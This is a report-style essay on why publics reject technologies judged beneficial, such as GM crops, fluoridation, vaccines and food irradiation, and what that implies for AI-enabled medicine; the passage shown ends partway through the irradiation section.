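# Public rejection of beneficial technologies and what it means for AI-enabled medicine

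## The question, the terms and the argument from past cases

Societies sometimes reject a technology for decades even though scientific bodies judge it safe and useful. One example is genetically modified (GM) food, which comes from crops whose DNA scientists have altered directly in the laboratory. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed almost 900 publications for *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016). It found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on the market carried more risk to human health than conventionally bred ones. Yet the Pew Research Center's *Many publics around world doubt safety of genetically modified foods* (2020) reported on surveys in 20 places, where a median of 48% called GM food unsafe to eat, 13% called it safe, and 37% did not know enough to have a view. In Russia, 70% thought it unsafe. Australia was the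 only place where as many people thought it safe as unsafe. France and Germany forbid their farmers to grow GM crops.

Food irradiation, water fluoridation and some vaccines have met similar public resistance. In a 2026 survey by the communications firm Edelman, 32% of people across 16 countries believed that fluoride in water was harmful or unhelpful to health (Fortune, 2026). Several writers now expect artificial intelligence to meet such resistance too, which would do the most harm in medicine, because a treatment cannot help patients who refuse it. Whether the older cases support that expectation depends a good deal on what "beneficial" and "rejection" mean.

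### What "beneficial" means

A technology is beneficial to particular people, at a particular dose, compared with a particular alternative. People who leave out these details can argue for years while meaning different things by "beneficial".

The National Academies committee found that farmers who adopted GM soybean, cotton and maize had generally benefited, though results varied with pests, farming practices and local infrastructure. It also found some evidence that insect-resistant crops had reduced insecticide poisonings. The benefit to shoppers is harder to see, because the only two engineered traits in wide commercial use at the time were resistance to insects and tolerance of weedkiller, which both mainly help growers. The committee found that insect-resistant crops lost less to pests than non-GM crops, but it saw no sign that GM crops had changed the rate at which American yields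 were already rising. The claim that GM crops are beneficial is therefore true for many farmers but doubtful for the average shopper in Milan.

Dose matters most for fluoride, which many water suppliers add to protect teeth. *Florida second state to ban community water fluoridation*, in ADA News, reports that the American Dental Association supports fluoridation at 0.7 milligrams per liter and cites a government estimate that it reduces tooth decay by 25%. That claim applies only to the recommended level, so evidence of harm at several times that level would not refute it, and it does not justify higher levels.

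To show a benefit, researchers need to compare similar groups with and without the technology, at the dose people get, on an outcome people care about, for long enough to see it. They can do this for a drug by assigning patients at random. For crops and water supplies, they mostly compare farms or towns and then debate whether other differences explain the results. Even the GM safety finding has a similar gap. No long-term study had directly followed people who ate GM food, so the committee relied on animal studies, chemical analysis and disease trends. Whether medical advice from an AI shows a benefit could depend on the comparison, since a chatbot might do worse than a good doctor but much better than no doctor, which is the alternative for some patients.

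All of this concerns potential benefit. Uptake is the share of potential beneficiaries who receive and use the technology, and realized benefit is the actual health or welfare gain at that level of uptake.

### Three forms of rejection

Rejection means lasting refusal of an available technology, and it matters who refuses. In individual refusal, a person declines something offered to them, as American parents do when they obtain an exemption from school vaccine rules. Exemptions rose from 3.3% to 3.6% in the 2024–25 school year, according to government data in EMARKETER's *Childhood vaccine doubts increase among US consumers*.

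Market avoidance happens earlier, when sellers do not offer a legal product because they expect buyers or campaigners to object. Many countries permit irradiated food, which has been exposed to radiation to kill germs, but few shops stock it, so most shoppers have never had the chance to turn it down.

Collective prohibition removes the technology for everyone through a vote, a law, a court or a regulator. In March 2025 Utah's governor signed the first state ban on adding fluoride to public water systems, according to ADA News' *Utah becomes first state to ban community water fluoridation*. Such a ban does not need majority support. In KSL's *Poll*, 47% of Utah's registered voters approved or somewhat approved of taking fluoride out of the water. Utahns can still legally buy fluoride without a prescription.

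Opinion polls measure none of these directly. A Spaniard who tells a pollster that GM food is unsafe may still buy corn chips without checking the label. The losses also differ in size, because a vaccine exemption affects one child (and whoever that child infects), while a ban takes the technology away from people who wanted it. AI in medicine could face any of the three, since a patient can decline it, a hospital can decide not to buy it, and a legislature can ban it.

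### Trust, acceptance and legitimacy

Trust is willingness to rely on a person, institution or system whose work one cannot check. Few people can evaluate the clinical trials behind a vaccine, for example. Acceptance means going along with a technology, either by using it or by tolerating it. Legitimacy is the belief that those who introduce or impose a technology have the right to do so and do it fairly.

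The three diverge more often than talk of "public trust" suggests. A parent may vaccinate a child against measles, think the vaccine safe, and still oppose requiring it for school. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 84% of Americans thought the benefits of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine outweighed its risks. *Surveys find strong confidence in childhood vaccines but deepening partisan divides*, published by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research center at the University of Minnesota, reports that 69% supported requiring it in schools, down from 82% in 2019. Together, the 84% and 69% figures imply that at least 15% of adults think the vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks but do not support the requirement.

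CIDRAP's *4 in 5 Americans support childhood vaccine requirements, poll finds* reports that 21% of adults opposed vaccine requirements. Of these, 79% gave parental choice as a major reason and only 40% gave concern about safety. Two-thirds thought that politics and big companies had too much influence over the agencies that enforce the rules, a complaint about both trust and legitimacy. PBS's *Utah becomes the first state to ban fluoride in public drinking water* reports that Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, compared fluoridation to being "medicated" by the government. His objection was about consent, so better data on tooth decay would not answer it.

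An activity can also be legal without the public seeing it as legitimate. England's care.data scheme was meant to extract patients' records from family doctors' systems for planning health services and for research. Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *The social licence for research*, attribute the public concern that followed to the lack of a "social license". They argue that society can expect more of an activity than formal regulation demands, so an organization that meets only the formal rules may face continuing challenge. Much of medical AI also learns from patient records, so it could raise similar concerns.

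People can also accept a technology without trusting it. Ngaire Woods, dean of the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, wrote in The Manila Times (2026) that American concern about AI was rising faster than the use of chatbots. Since both were rising, at least some people were probably using a technology that worried them.

### Does the phrase prejudge the public?

Anyone who writes about the "rejection of beneficial technologies" seems to have decided already that the public was wrong, which is a fair objection to the phrase. In the Edelman survey, people who believed three or more contested health claims were as likely as others to have attended university and more likely to follow health news, according to Scientific American's *‘Staggering’ number of people believe unproven claims about vaccines, raw milk*, so simple ignorance is a poor explanation for their beliefs. Colin Strong,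 who leads behavioral science at the polling firm Ipsos, warned in the same article against patronizing people who may have legitimate reasons for challenging established views. The National Academies committee saw no health reason to make GM labels mandatory, but conceded that the issue involved "value choices that technical assessments alone cannot answer."

The phrase "public rejection of beneficial technologies" is defensible if "beneficial" describes outcomes and "rejection" describes what people did, without judging whether they should have done it. A town's voters can reject fluoridation because they care more about consent, even though it would have prevented some tooth decay. The town then has more fillings as a result, and the size of that effect is worth knowing whichever way one would have voted.

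The list still has one bias. GM crops, irradiation, fluoridation and vaccines are on it because scientific bodies approved of them. If it also included technologies that the public resisted and experts later abandoned, the public would look wiser.

### Three kinds of AI-enabled medicine

AI-enabled medicine includes technologies that patients would experience very differently. An AI-derived therapy is a drug or vaccine that researchers test in ordinary clinical trials after using AI to find or design its molecule or to identify its target in the body. Halicin, an antibiotic candidate that a machine-learning system identified, kills resistant bacteria and is an early example of such a discovery. A patient would take an AI-derived drug like any other and might never learn that AI helped produce it.

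AI also works alongside clinicians. Software analyzes a scan, ranks patients by urgency or monitors them for complications after surgery, and a doctor or nurse reviews the output and makes the final decision. Under this arrangement, known as human oversight, the patient still deals with a person.

Other systems advise patients directly. For example, someone describes a rash or chest pain to a chatbot and gets back an explanation or a recommendation. In this report, "AI advice" means any diagnosis, explanation or recommendation that an AI system produces, whether or not a clinician reviews it.

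### The argument and what would defeat it

Woods writes that GM foods and vaccines lost public confidence as people lost faith in the institutions behind them, and she sees similar concerns, which she calls "not unfounded," emerging around AI. An earlier essay, *Genetically Modified Organisms*, is subtitled *A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance*. Neither work is mainly about medicine. Applied to medicine, the argument from past cases to AI has four premises.

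1. The past technologies were beneficial.
2. People lastingly rejected them.
3. Identifiable features predicted the rejection.
4. AI-enabled medicine shares those features.

Conclusion: AI-enabled medicine will lose much of its benefit to rejection.

Premise 1 fails for any technology whose gains turn out to be small, or to disappear when compared with a realistic alternative. It is also weaker where the gains went to people other than those who refused. The GM findings on yield already cast some doubt on the premise. If Europeans gave up little by refusing GM food, their refusal is a poor guide to what patients would do when offered a medicine that works.

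Evidence against premise 2 would be refusal that faded, stayed within a minority, or existed only in answers to pollsters. For vaccines, poll results depend heavily on the question asked. In February 2026, 84% of Americans said in Reuters' *Poll* (2026) that vaccines for diseases like measles were safe for children. The share who call childhood vaccines "very safe" was 54% in 2019, 70% in 2022 and 57% in 2026, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2026), which looks more like a temporary rise during the pandemic than a collapse. But Woods cites a fall in the share who think vaccination "extremely important," from 64% in 2001 to 40% in 2024, and support for school requirements has also fallen.

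The figures on GM food need the same care. Woods reports that the share of Americans who think it is safe fell from 37% in 2014 to 27% in 2020. But Pew's 2020 survey let people answer that they did not know enough, which tends to reduce the other answers, so part of the fall may come from the wording. Behavior is better evidence than opinion here. More than 200 million Americans were still drinking fluoridated water when Utah banned fluoridation.

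Premise 3 is the hardest to establish, because it requires showing that accepted technologies lacked the features that rejected ones share. In the World Economic Forum's *Why do people resist new technologies?*, Calestous Juma, a scholar of innovation who studied 600 years of such disputes, argued that people resist when a technology seems to replace human abilities instead of extending them, when a few will gain while many bear the risk, and when the risks come soon and the benefits late. Yet his own examples include the cellphone, which nearly everyone eventually bought even though the first American models cost $4,000 and struck people as toys for the rich. Few people at the time, however, feared that somebody else's phone would harm them.

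Trust in institutions, Woods's preferred predictor, also has problems. She names South Korea and India among the countries where people trust their government more than Americans do and are more excited about AI, but in Pew's survey 57% of South Koreans and 58% of Indians called GM food unsafe. Although the polls are years apart and ask about different things, high trust in government evidently does not guarantee that people will accept every technology, and a country's suspicion of GM food is a bad predictor of its view of AI.

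Medicine may also be a special case, which would undo premise 4. Support for medical biotechnology has consistently been higher than support for food biotechnology, according to the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studied the history of GM food. An experiment in Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* also suggests that people treat medicine differently. The researchers randomly assigned 744 American adults to read news excerpts about AI advances in language, medicine and dating, and 747 to read about advances in the same fields that did not involve AI. Readers trusted the AI advances less in every field, but the gap was smallest in medicine, where it was due mainly to weaker excitement and very little to fear. This evidence is only suggestive, because reading an excerpt is very different from accepting a treatment.

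Other results support premise 4 for some uses of AI. Jutzi and colleagues, cited in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, found that 94% of patients would accept AI assistance in skin cancer screening and 41% would accept AI alone. This is roughly what we would expect from Juma's point about replacement. The premise could well hold for a chatbot that replaces a doctor but not for a drug that a computer helped design.

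Even if all four premises are true, they don't justify the word "much" in the conclusion, because none of them supplies a quantity. Two technologies can share every feature on Juma's list and lose very different amounts of benefit, depending on how many people refuse them, whether anyone bans them, and what patients use instead. Scholars who compare AI with nuclear weapons have faced a related problem. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) explains that carrying a policy over from one field to another requires the two to be closely similar, while drawing a cautionary lesson requires much less similarity. The history of GM food might teach a drug company something useful about labeling without giving it any estimate of how many patients will refuse its drugs.

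## Genetically modified crops: blocked before most consumers could choose

Plant breeders have always changed the DNA of crops by crossing plants and keeping the best offspring. Genetic engineering lets them add a particular gene, even one from a species that could never cross with the crop. Scientists have engineered many traits this way, but almost all the GM crops that farmers grow are designed to tolerate herbicides, resist insects, or both.

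Insect-resistant crops, usually called Bt crops, carry genes from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. These genes make the plant produce a protein that destroys cells in the gut of certain insects, killing caterpillars that eat the leaves. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. Both traits reduce losses to pests or weeds without increasing the plant's potential harvest, so their benefit depends on how bad those pests and weeds are.

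### How large the benefits are

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) pooled 147 studies of GM soybean, maize and cotton. On average, GM crops raised yields by 22%, cut the quantity of pesticide used by 37% and raised farmers' profits by 68%, even though GM seed cost more. The effects differed greatly between the two traits, insect resistance and herbicide tolerance.

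| Change compared with non-GM crops | Insect-resistant | Herbicide-tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | +25% | +9% |
| Pesticide quantity | −42% | No clear change |
| Pesticide cost | −43% | −25% |
| Farmer profit | +69% | +64%, but not statistically significant |

The claim that GM crops reduce pesticide use is true of Bt crops but unsupported for herbicide-tolerant ones, whose growers often just switched to a cheaper chemical.

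Klümper and Qaim found no significant sign that industry-funded studies reported larger gains. A harder problem is that farmers who try new seed may already be better farmers, which the National Academies committee warned could inflate the apparent advantage. In the pooled studies, yield gains were about 7 percentage points lower in field trials than on surveyed farms. Klümper and Qaim attribute this to heavier pest damage on ordinary farms. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if more skilled farmers chose GM seed.

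Hansen and Wingender (2023), in *National and Global Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*, avoid much of this problem by studying whole countries. They compared crops that have GM varieties with crops that don't, such as wheat, before and after each country allowed GM planting, and used countries that never allowed it as a control. Good weather or richer farmers would raise a country's wheat yields as well as its cotton yields, so the comparison removes their effect. They estimate that without GM crops the world would have needed 3.4% more cropland to produce its 2019 output, and that planting bans have limited the gains to a third of their potential.

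Hansen and Wingender (2022) estimate that GM crops added about $39 billion to farm output in 2019 and that bans prevented another $69 billion. The second figure is an extrapolation and values the extra harvests at existing farm prices, which would probably fall if harvests grew. Where the gains occur matters more here than their total. In countries with incomes and climates like those of the United States, Hansen and Wingender found no effect of GM varieties on national maize and soybean yields. In India, where farmers grow GM cotton but may not grow GM maize, they estimate that national maize yields could rise by as much as 64%. Most of western Europe is closer to Iowa than to India in income and exposure to frost, so its farmers probably lost little yield by not growing GM crops, though some gave up easier pest control.

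Shoppers gained even less. *The General Equilibrium Effect of Genetically Modified Crops and Trade Policies* (Barbosa, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a preliminary trade model to estimate that GM crops would lower crop prices by about 1.3% worldwide and 0.4% in the United States if no country restricted them. The model leaves out animal feed, which uses a large part of the harvest, so the true figures may differ. But crops make up only a fraction of the price of bread or chicken, so few shoppers would notice a change of that size.

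The first premise, that the past technologies were beneficial, therefore holds for many farmers, especially in poor, warm countries, but hardly for the European shoppers in whose name governments blocked the crops.

### Safety, and the harms that did occur

Europe's refusal let the National Academies committee compare disease trends between North Americans, who had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, and western Europeans, who mostly had not. Cancer rates changed in generally similar ways. Celiac disease and autism rose in Britain much as they did in the United States. The committee admitted that such data contain several sources of bias, and that any new food, GM or not, might have subtle effects that careful study misses.

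The safety of glyphosate is a separate dispute. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans, but the European Food Safety Authority later judged a cancer risk unlikely. Farmers also spray glyphosate on fields without GM crops, but companies designed most herbicide-tolerant crops for use with it, so critics can fairly count any harm from it against those crops.

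The clearest damage was on farms. Weeds exposed to the same herbicide year after year evolve resistance, and the committee found that glyphosate-resistant weeds had become a major problem in places that relied heavily on glyphosate. Insects can also adapt to Bt. American regulators slowed this by requiring plants to contain enough Bt protein to kill partially resistant insects, and by requiring farmers to keep a refuge of ordinary plants nearby, where susceptible insects could survive and mate with the rare resistant ones. Resistance appeared where farmers skipped refuges or planted varieties with lower doses. By 2016 the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, was resistant to two Bt proteins across much of India.

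Critics of the seed companies also had reasonable concerns. The committee found that patent holders with large legal budgets can limit what small farmers and plant breeders do, and that non-GM varieties had become scarcer in the United States and Brazil. It could not tell whether concentration in the seed market had raised prices, and asked for research on the question.

### How Europe closed its market

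The world's GM crop area grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 39.9 million in 1999, most of it in the Americas, and American soybeans and maize soon reached Europe. The timing was bad because mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease that people could catch from beef, had just discredited officials who had called British beef safe. Hansen and Wingender also blame slow European approvals, which gave campaigners time to organize. They point to a similar pattern in Latin America, where Bolivia and Colombia allowed risk assessments and field trials at the same time and approved GM crops before the opposition spread from Europe. Peruvian law required one after the other, and the attempt to approve GM crops there failed.

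Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece, but only from 22% to 25% in the Netherlands, according to survey figures in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018). One analysis in the same source links the change to the amount of press coverage, whether or not the coverage was negative.

Retailers removed GM ingredients before most shoppers could choose whether to buy them. Iceland Foods, a British supermarket chain, announced that it would stop using GM ingredients in its own-brand products, and nearly every large supermarket chain and food manufacturer in Europe followed. Because suppliers depend on their buyers, pressure on shops passes to processors, then grain traders, then farmers. Campaigners therefore needed to worry only a fairly small number of companies, rather than persuade millions of people to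 change what they bought, and those companies could replace GM soybean oil with ordinary soybean oil at little cost.

EU governments then stopped approving new GM crops, a halt that began in 1998 or 1999, depending on how one dates it, and formally ended in 2004. By then the EU had adopted rules for tracing and labeling GM food, but supermarkets had already removed it from their shelves, so shoppers had few labeled products to choose from. Since 2015, EU law has also allowed each country to ban planting, even of crops that the EU has approved. A GM potato was approved in 2010, left the market, and lost its approval in court in 2013. The only GM crop that farmers still grow in the EU is a Bt maize, mainly in Spain.

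Europe's refusal of GM crops has a large exception, however, because its livestock eat imported GM soybeans. EU law does not require labels on the resulting meat, milk or eggs, so many Europeans who tell pollsters they oppose GM food have been eating products from animals raised on GM feed for decades.

### Wide planting in the Americas

By 2019 the United States, Brazil, Argentina and Canada had about 84% of the world's GM crop area, according to planting figures in Barbosa and colleagues. Most of the harvest becomes animal feed, oil, starch or syrup, and few people know they are eating it, so the planted area doesn't show that consumers accepted GM food.

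GM crops that people would recognize in their food mostly did much worse. Mohorčich describes how NewLeaf, an insect-resistant potato, disappeared after restaurant chains and caterers told American farmers that they feared campaigns about GM french fries. American farmers did not take up GM wheat or rice either, despite successful tests. Production of the first GM crop on the market, a Chinese tobacco, also ended when cigarette makers worried that smokers would object.

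The Flavr Savr tomato, engineered to keep longer, is the one decent test of what shoppers do with an open choice. It went on sale in the United States in 1994 with a label, a brochure explaining the engineering and a telephone number for questions, and people bought it. Its developer, whose geneticists knew little about shipping fruit, lost money on it and was eventually acquired by Monsanto. This was one product in one country before the controversy took off, so we can't infer from it how Europeans would have behaved in 1999, but it suggests that labeling alone need not prevent sales.

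### Golden Rice

If GM food failed because it offered consumers nothing, Golden Rice should have fared better. Rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in the grain. Scientists added genes so that the grain makes it too, which turns the rice yellow. They wanted to help children in poor families who eat mostly rice and lack vitamin A, a deficiency that can cause blindness and death.

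The Philippines issued a permit for commercial planting of Golden Rice in July 2021, according to PhilRice (2024), the government institute that developed the local variety. In October 2022, Greenpeace Southeast Asia and MASIPAG, a network of farmers, scientists and campaign groups, petitioned the Supreme Court. The Inquirer reports that in April 2023 the court issued a writ of kalikasan ("nature"), a Philippine remedy against large-scale environmental harm. The case then went to the Court of Appeals, which revoked the permit on April 17, 2024 and ordered a stop to planting and field testing until questions about safety, health and the law were answered. The judges relied on the constitutional right to health and on environmental integrity, according to the Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* (2024). The ruling also stopped an insect-resistant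 eggplant.

Opponents also had objections besides toxicity. A commentary in The Philippine Star (2024) called the crops "unwanted, unnecessary" and argued for farmer-led ecological methods. The claim that they are unnecessary is a serious objection, since children can also get vitamin A from supplements and other foods. Almost nobody has eaten Golden Rice outside trials, so its health benefit and the number of lives lost to delay are still projections, and the ban makes the benefit hard to measure.

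PhilRice asked the Supreme Court later in 2024 to reverse the ruling, and the appeal appears to still be pending in late 2026. *High-Zinc Rice Achieves High Yield in Ilocos Norte Pilot in the Philippines* (2026), published by ISAAA, an organization that promotes agricultural biotechnology, reports a successful pilot harvest. The headline calls the crop high-zinc rice but the summary calls it Golden Rice, so it is unclear from the article whether anyone is growing Golden Rice again.

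Philippine regulators still approve GM crops. Farmers there have grown Bt maize since the early 2000s, and ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the government approved another engineered rice, high in iron and zinc, for commercial planting. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports that MASIPAG has already objected, citing weak safeguards and threats to crop diversity and farmers' livelihoods. The ISAAA article also describes a two-day biotechnology event that ISAAA and CropLife Philippines, an industry group, held for members of the judiciary, including representatives of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals. Bayer CropScience, a seed company, co-hosted a workshop in 2025. The judges may well have learned some useful biology, but these events do not reassure people who already suspect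 that companies write the rules.

### Scientists and the public

In 2014 the Pew Research Center asked American adults and members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a general scientific society, whether GM food was safe to eat. Of the scientists, 88% said it was, compared with 37% of the adults. This was the widest gap in the survey. Two-thirds of the adults also thought that scientists lacked a clear understanding of the health effects, so many of those who disagreed with the scientific consensus didn't think one existed.

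Later polls showed no sign of convergence. The share of Americans who told Pew that GM foods were worse for health than other foods rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018.

The 88% partly reflects scientists' trust in other scientists, because AAAS members work in every field and a physicist who calls GM food safe is mostly trusting biologists. The two groups may also have understood the question differently. A scientist can take "safe" to mean that nobody has found a harm, while a parent may take it to mean that they would give the food to their child even when the alternative costs the same. Many of the comments the National Academies committee received were about law and social policy, and some opponents object on moral grounds that no feeding trial could address.

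### Europe's new rules for gene-edited plants

The EU has partly changed course on gene editing, which alters a plant's DNA at a chosen spot, often without adding anything from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with such newer methods fell under the GMO law. On June 17, 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted a regulation that exempts many of these plants. It entered into force on July 16, 2026 but will not apply until July 17, 2028 (European Commission, 2026).

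The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) defines two categories. Category 1 covers plants whose changes could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding, within limits on the number and size of the changes. The law will treat these like ordinary crops. Category 2 covers other edited plants. These still need authorization and labels, and any member state may ban their cultivation. Plants that carry genes from species they could not cross with remain under the old GMO law.

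Lawmakers also barred herbicide-tolerant plants, and plants that make a known insecticide, from category 1. These two traits account for nearly all the evidence of benefit, while the traits still eligible for this easier route have much shorter records. The reasons mentioned in the text include resistant weeds and harm to pollinators, but a ranking of traits by the strength of their evidence would look different. Organic farmers may not use category 1 plants. Gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no route to approval, according to *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026).

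Food from category 1 plants will carry no special label, although the seed will. Laboratories often cannot tell such a plant from a conventionally bred one, so a food label would be hard to enforce. In a statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), critics accused lawmakers of abolishing "minimum rights" for consumers, breeders and the food sector. They have a point about choice. For a quarter of a century European shoppers had almost no labelled genetically modified food to buy, and from 2028 they may be able to buy food from category 1 plants without a label to identify it.

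### Why the bans and the empty shelves lasted

In Europe, government restrictions and supermarkets' avoidance of GM ingredients reinforced each other. Once supermarkets had dropped the ingredients, shoppers did not miss them, so a government could block approvals without annoying any voters except some farmers. While approvals were blocked, no supermarket had a reason to be the first to bring the products back. Exporters' concern about European sales then spread the restrictions abroad. Mexico permitted GM soybeans in 2012 but withdrew permission almost immediately because honey producers feared losing sales to the EU, and many African governments keep bans with European buyers in mind. Hansen and Wingender observe that few countries change their policy once they have settled on one.

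Individual refusal plays almost no part in this history. The GM case therefore supports the second premise, lasting rejection, in a form that polls of patients would not detect. If AI-enabled medicine follows the same path, hospitals, insurers, drug companies and regulators that expect trouble will make the decisions, perhaps before many patients have an opinion.

Whether those institutions would behave like Iceland Foods depends on how much they would lose by avoiding the technology. A supermarket could drop GM soybean oil because the substitute was just as good. A hospital that dropped a better drug would have sicker patients and doctors who knew why, which may be part of the reason that insulin from engineered microbes became routine while engineered food did not. Golden Rice is a reason for caution, because it was meant for poor children who had never had it and so could not miss it when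 a court blocked it.

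## Food irradiation: approved but hardly sold

European supermarkets could drop GM ingredients because shoppers gained almost nothing from them. Irradiated meat lowers shoppers' risk of food poisoning, yet few American grocers have ever stocked much of it.

### How radiation kills germs

To irradiate food, a processing plant exposes it, often already packaged, to gamma rays, X-rays or an electron beam. This radiation is ionizing, meaning it has enough energy to knock electrons off atoms. Some of it breaks the DNA of bacteria and parasites directly. Much of the rest strikes water and creates free radicals, reactive fragments of molecules that also damage DNA. An organism with enough of this damage cannot multiply.

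The dose is the energy that each kilogram of food absorbs, and one kilogray (kGy) is 1,000 joules per kilogram. Even 10 kGy, a high dose for food, would warm water by only about 2.4°C, so raw meat stays raw. A germ's sensitivity is measured by its D10, the dose that kills 90% of it. In ground turkey the D10 rises from 0.16 kGy at 30°C to 0.29 kGy at −30°C, because free radicals move less easily through ice, according to the Institute of Food Technologists' *Irradiation and Food Safety*. Killing all but one germ in 100,000 takes five times the D10, or 0.8 kGy in the warm meat and 1.45 kGy in the frozen meat. Smaller organisms are harder to hit, so viruses often survive doses that kill bacteria.

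The food does not become radioactive, because it never touches the source and the radiation passes through it. Only radiation more energetic than regulators permit could make its atoms radioactive to any meaningful degree. But irradiation does not protect against later contamination, and USDA's *Irradiation and Food Safety FAQ* warns meat plants that irradiation cannot replace good sanitation.

### The evidence on safety, nutrients and taste

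In 1980 a joint expert committee of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the World Health Organization (WHO) concluded that irradiating any food up to an average dose of 10 kGy posed no toxicological hazard and no special nutritional problem, according to a later WHO report. WHO's *High-dose irradiation* reports that a second group, which met in 1997, found food irradiated above 10 kGy both safe and nutritionally adequate. The EU's Scientific Committee on Food (2003) reviewed that work and was not persuaded that the 10 kGy limit should be removed.

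Irradiation reduces the levels of some vitamins in food. Thiamine is especially sensitive, and the loss grows with the dose, though cooking destroys thiamine too. On its page *Food Irradiation*, the US Food and Drug Administration says that irradiation does not compromise nutritional quality. That is fair for a mixed diet but too sweeping for every vitamin in every food.

Radiation also creates new chemicals in food, including hydrocarbons, furans and 2-alkylcyclobutanones, which come from fat. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) notes in its *Scientific Opinion on the Chemical Safety of Irradiation of Food* that most of these substances also form in other kinds of food processing. Some cats that ate irradiated food had developed neurological problems, and EFSA wanted more research on whether this mattered for people. According to FoodNavigator's *EFSA backs safety of food irradiation,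 highlights new application criteria* (2011), EFSA saw no immediate cause for concern because Europeans ate so little irradiated food. That reason would be weaker in a country where irradiated food was common.

Food & Water Watch's *Food Irradiation* (2021), a campaign report first published in 2006 with the Center for Food Safety, makes a broader case against the technology. It cites a 2001 study that linked 2-alkylcyclobutanones to the promotion of colon tumors in rats, but most of the report concerns food quality, where its evidence is hard to dismiss. It quotes food scientists who found sulfurous smells in irradiated pork and a rancid taste in hamburgers treated at only 1 kGy. In 2003, trained tasters at Consumer Reports noticed a slight taste of singed hair in most of the irradiated beef and chicken they tried, even in a bun with ketchup. The FDA maintains that irradiation does not noticeably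 change taste.

Ordinary eaters seem to mind the taste of irradiated food less than trained tasters do. Agri Marketing's *Education, Education, Education* reports that the restaurant chain Dairy Queen began selling irradiated hamburgers in 2002 and that customers rated them 4.07 out of 5 on average. But these customers had just chosen to buy a hamburger, which made them more likely to rate it well, and they had no ordinary one to compare it with.

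### Forty years of petitions

In the Food Additives Amendment of 1958, the US Congress classed sources of radiation as food additives, although irradiation adds no ingredient. Companies therefore had to petition the FDA and show that each use was safe before selling irradiated food. The FDA first found food irradiation safe in 1963. Diehl (1979) quotes an earlier review's prediction that irradiation would be "a dead issue" if item-by-item testing and petitions lasted to the end of the 1970s.

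The FDA allowed irradiation of poultry to control germs in 1990. In July 1994 Isomedix, an equipment maker, asked for permission to treat beef, and Scientific American's *What's the Beef?* describes the petition as stalled at the agency. The FDA approved irradiation of red meat in 1997, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) finished its own rules in late 1999. Irradiated ground beef went on sale in May 2000, almost six years after the petition.

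Packages of irradiated food in the United States must carry the radura, a green symbol resembling a flower in a circle, and the words "treated with radiation" or "treated by irradiation." The FDA later proposed dropping the label in some cases and allowing terms such as "cold pasteurized" in others. In *Labeling of Irradiated Foods*, the Center for Food Safety accused the agency of trying to "fool consumers." The comparison with pasteurization has some merit, since both processes use energy to kill germs, and the USDA makes it too. But shoppers who want to know about radiation would learn less from the new wording, and the FDA still requires the old wording.

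The EU placed tighter limits on what companies could sell. Its common list of permitted foods, which dates from 1999, contains only dried aromatic herbs, spices and vegetable seasonings. Some member states also kept older national permissions for foods such as frog legs and poultry. In 2011 EFSA advised that decisions on what to irradiate should depend on factors such as the bacterial reduction required and whether the food is fresh, frozen or dried, but the EU did not expand its list.

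### The rise and fall of irradiated beef

Irradiated poultry and pork were legal throughout the late 1990s, but only four American stores routinely offered irradiated food, according to the USDA. This is a fairly clear case of market avoidance, because large food companies had decided against irradiation, often under threat of boycott.

Irradiated ground beef did better for a while. Giant Food, Hy-Vee and several other supermarket chains introduced it in autumn 2002 (Callahan, 2002, *Supermarkets Test Appetite for Irradiated Meat*). By April 2003 more than 6,500 American stores sold it. Most relied on one supplier, SureBeam of San Diego, which treated meat with electron beams and had 85% of the country's ground beef production capacity under exclusive contract, according to IFT's *Food Irradiation Future Still Bright*.

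SureBeam filed for bankruptcy in January 2004 and stopped work. *SureBeam Leaving Retailers in the Cold* (Vosburgh, 2004) reported allegations of mismanagement and a federal investigation. Robertson, on the trade site just-food, attributed the collapse to a dispute among accountants, while the food scientist Dennis Olson, in the IFT article, put more weight on overhead costs. None of them cited consumer rejection as the cause. According to IFT's *Food Irradiation Update*, a separate irradiation plant in Pennsylvania found buyers for its meat but closed after about 18 months because its parent company left the business.

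Still, a popular product usually finds another supplier. Progressive Grocer's *Tops, Wegmans Among Retailers with No Irradiated Beef* reports that a spokeswoman for the supermarket chain Tops expected little effect on its beef sales because demand for irradiated beef had been limited. Price may also have hurt demand. The USDA's estimate of the extra cost rose from 2–5 cents a pound in 2000 to 13–20 cents in 2003. In the summer of 2004 the department rejected all three sets of bids to supply irradiated beef for school lunches, according to Food & Water Watch.

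### What people paid for an irradiated sandwich

Surveys can't show whether someone would pay for irradiated food, so economists set up auctions with real money and pork. *Consumer Preferences for Food Irradiation* (Fox, Hayes and Shogren, 2002) reports the best-known one. The researchers gave each of 87 household food shoppers in Ames, Iowa, an ordinary pork sandwich with the usual small risk of disease from *Trichinella*, a parasitic worm. Participants could bid to exchange it for an irradiated sandwich that the researchers guaranteed would not cause the disease, and everyone had to eat one of the two before leaving.

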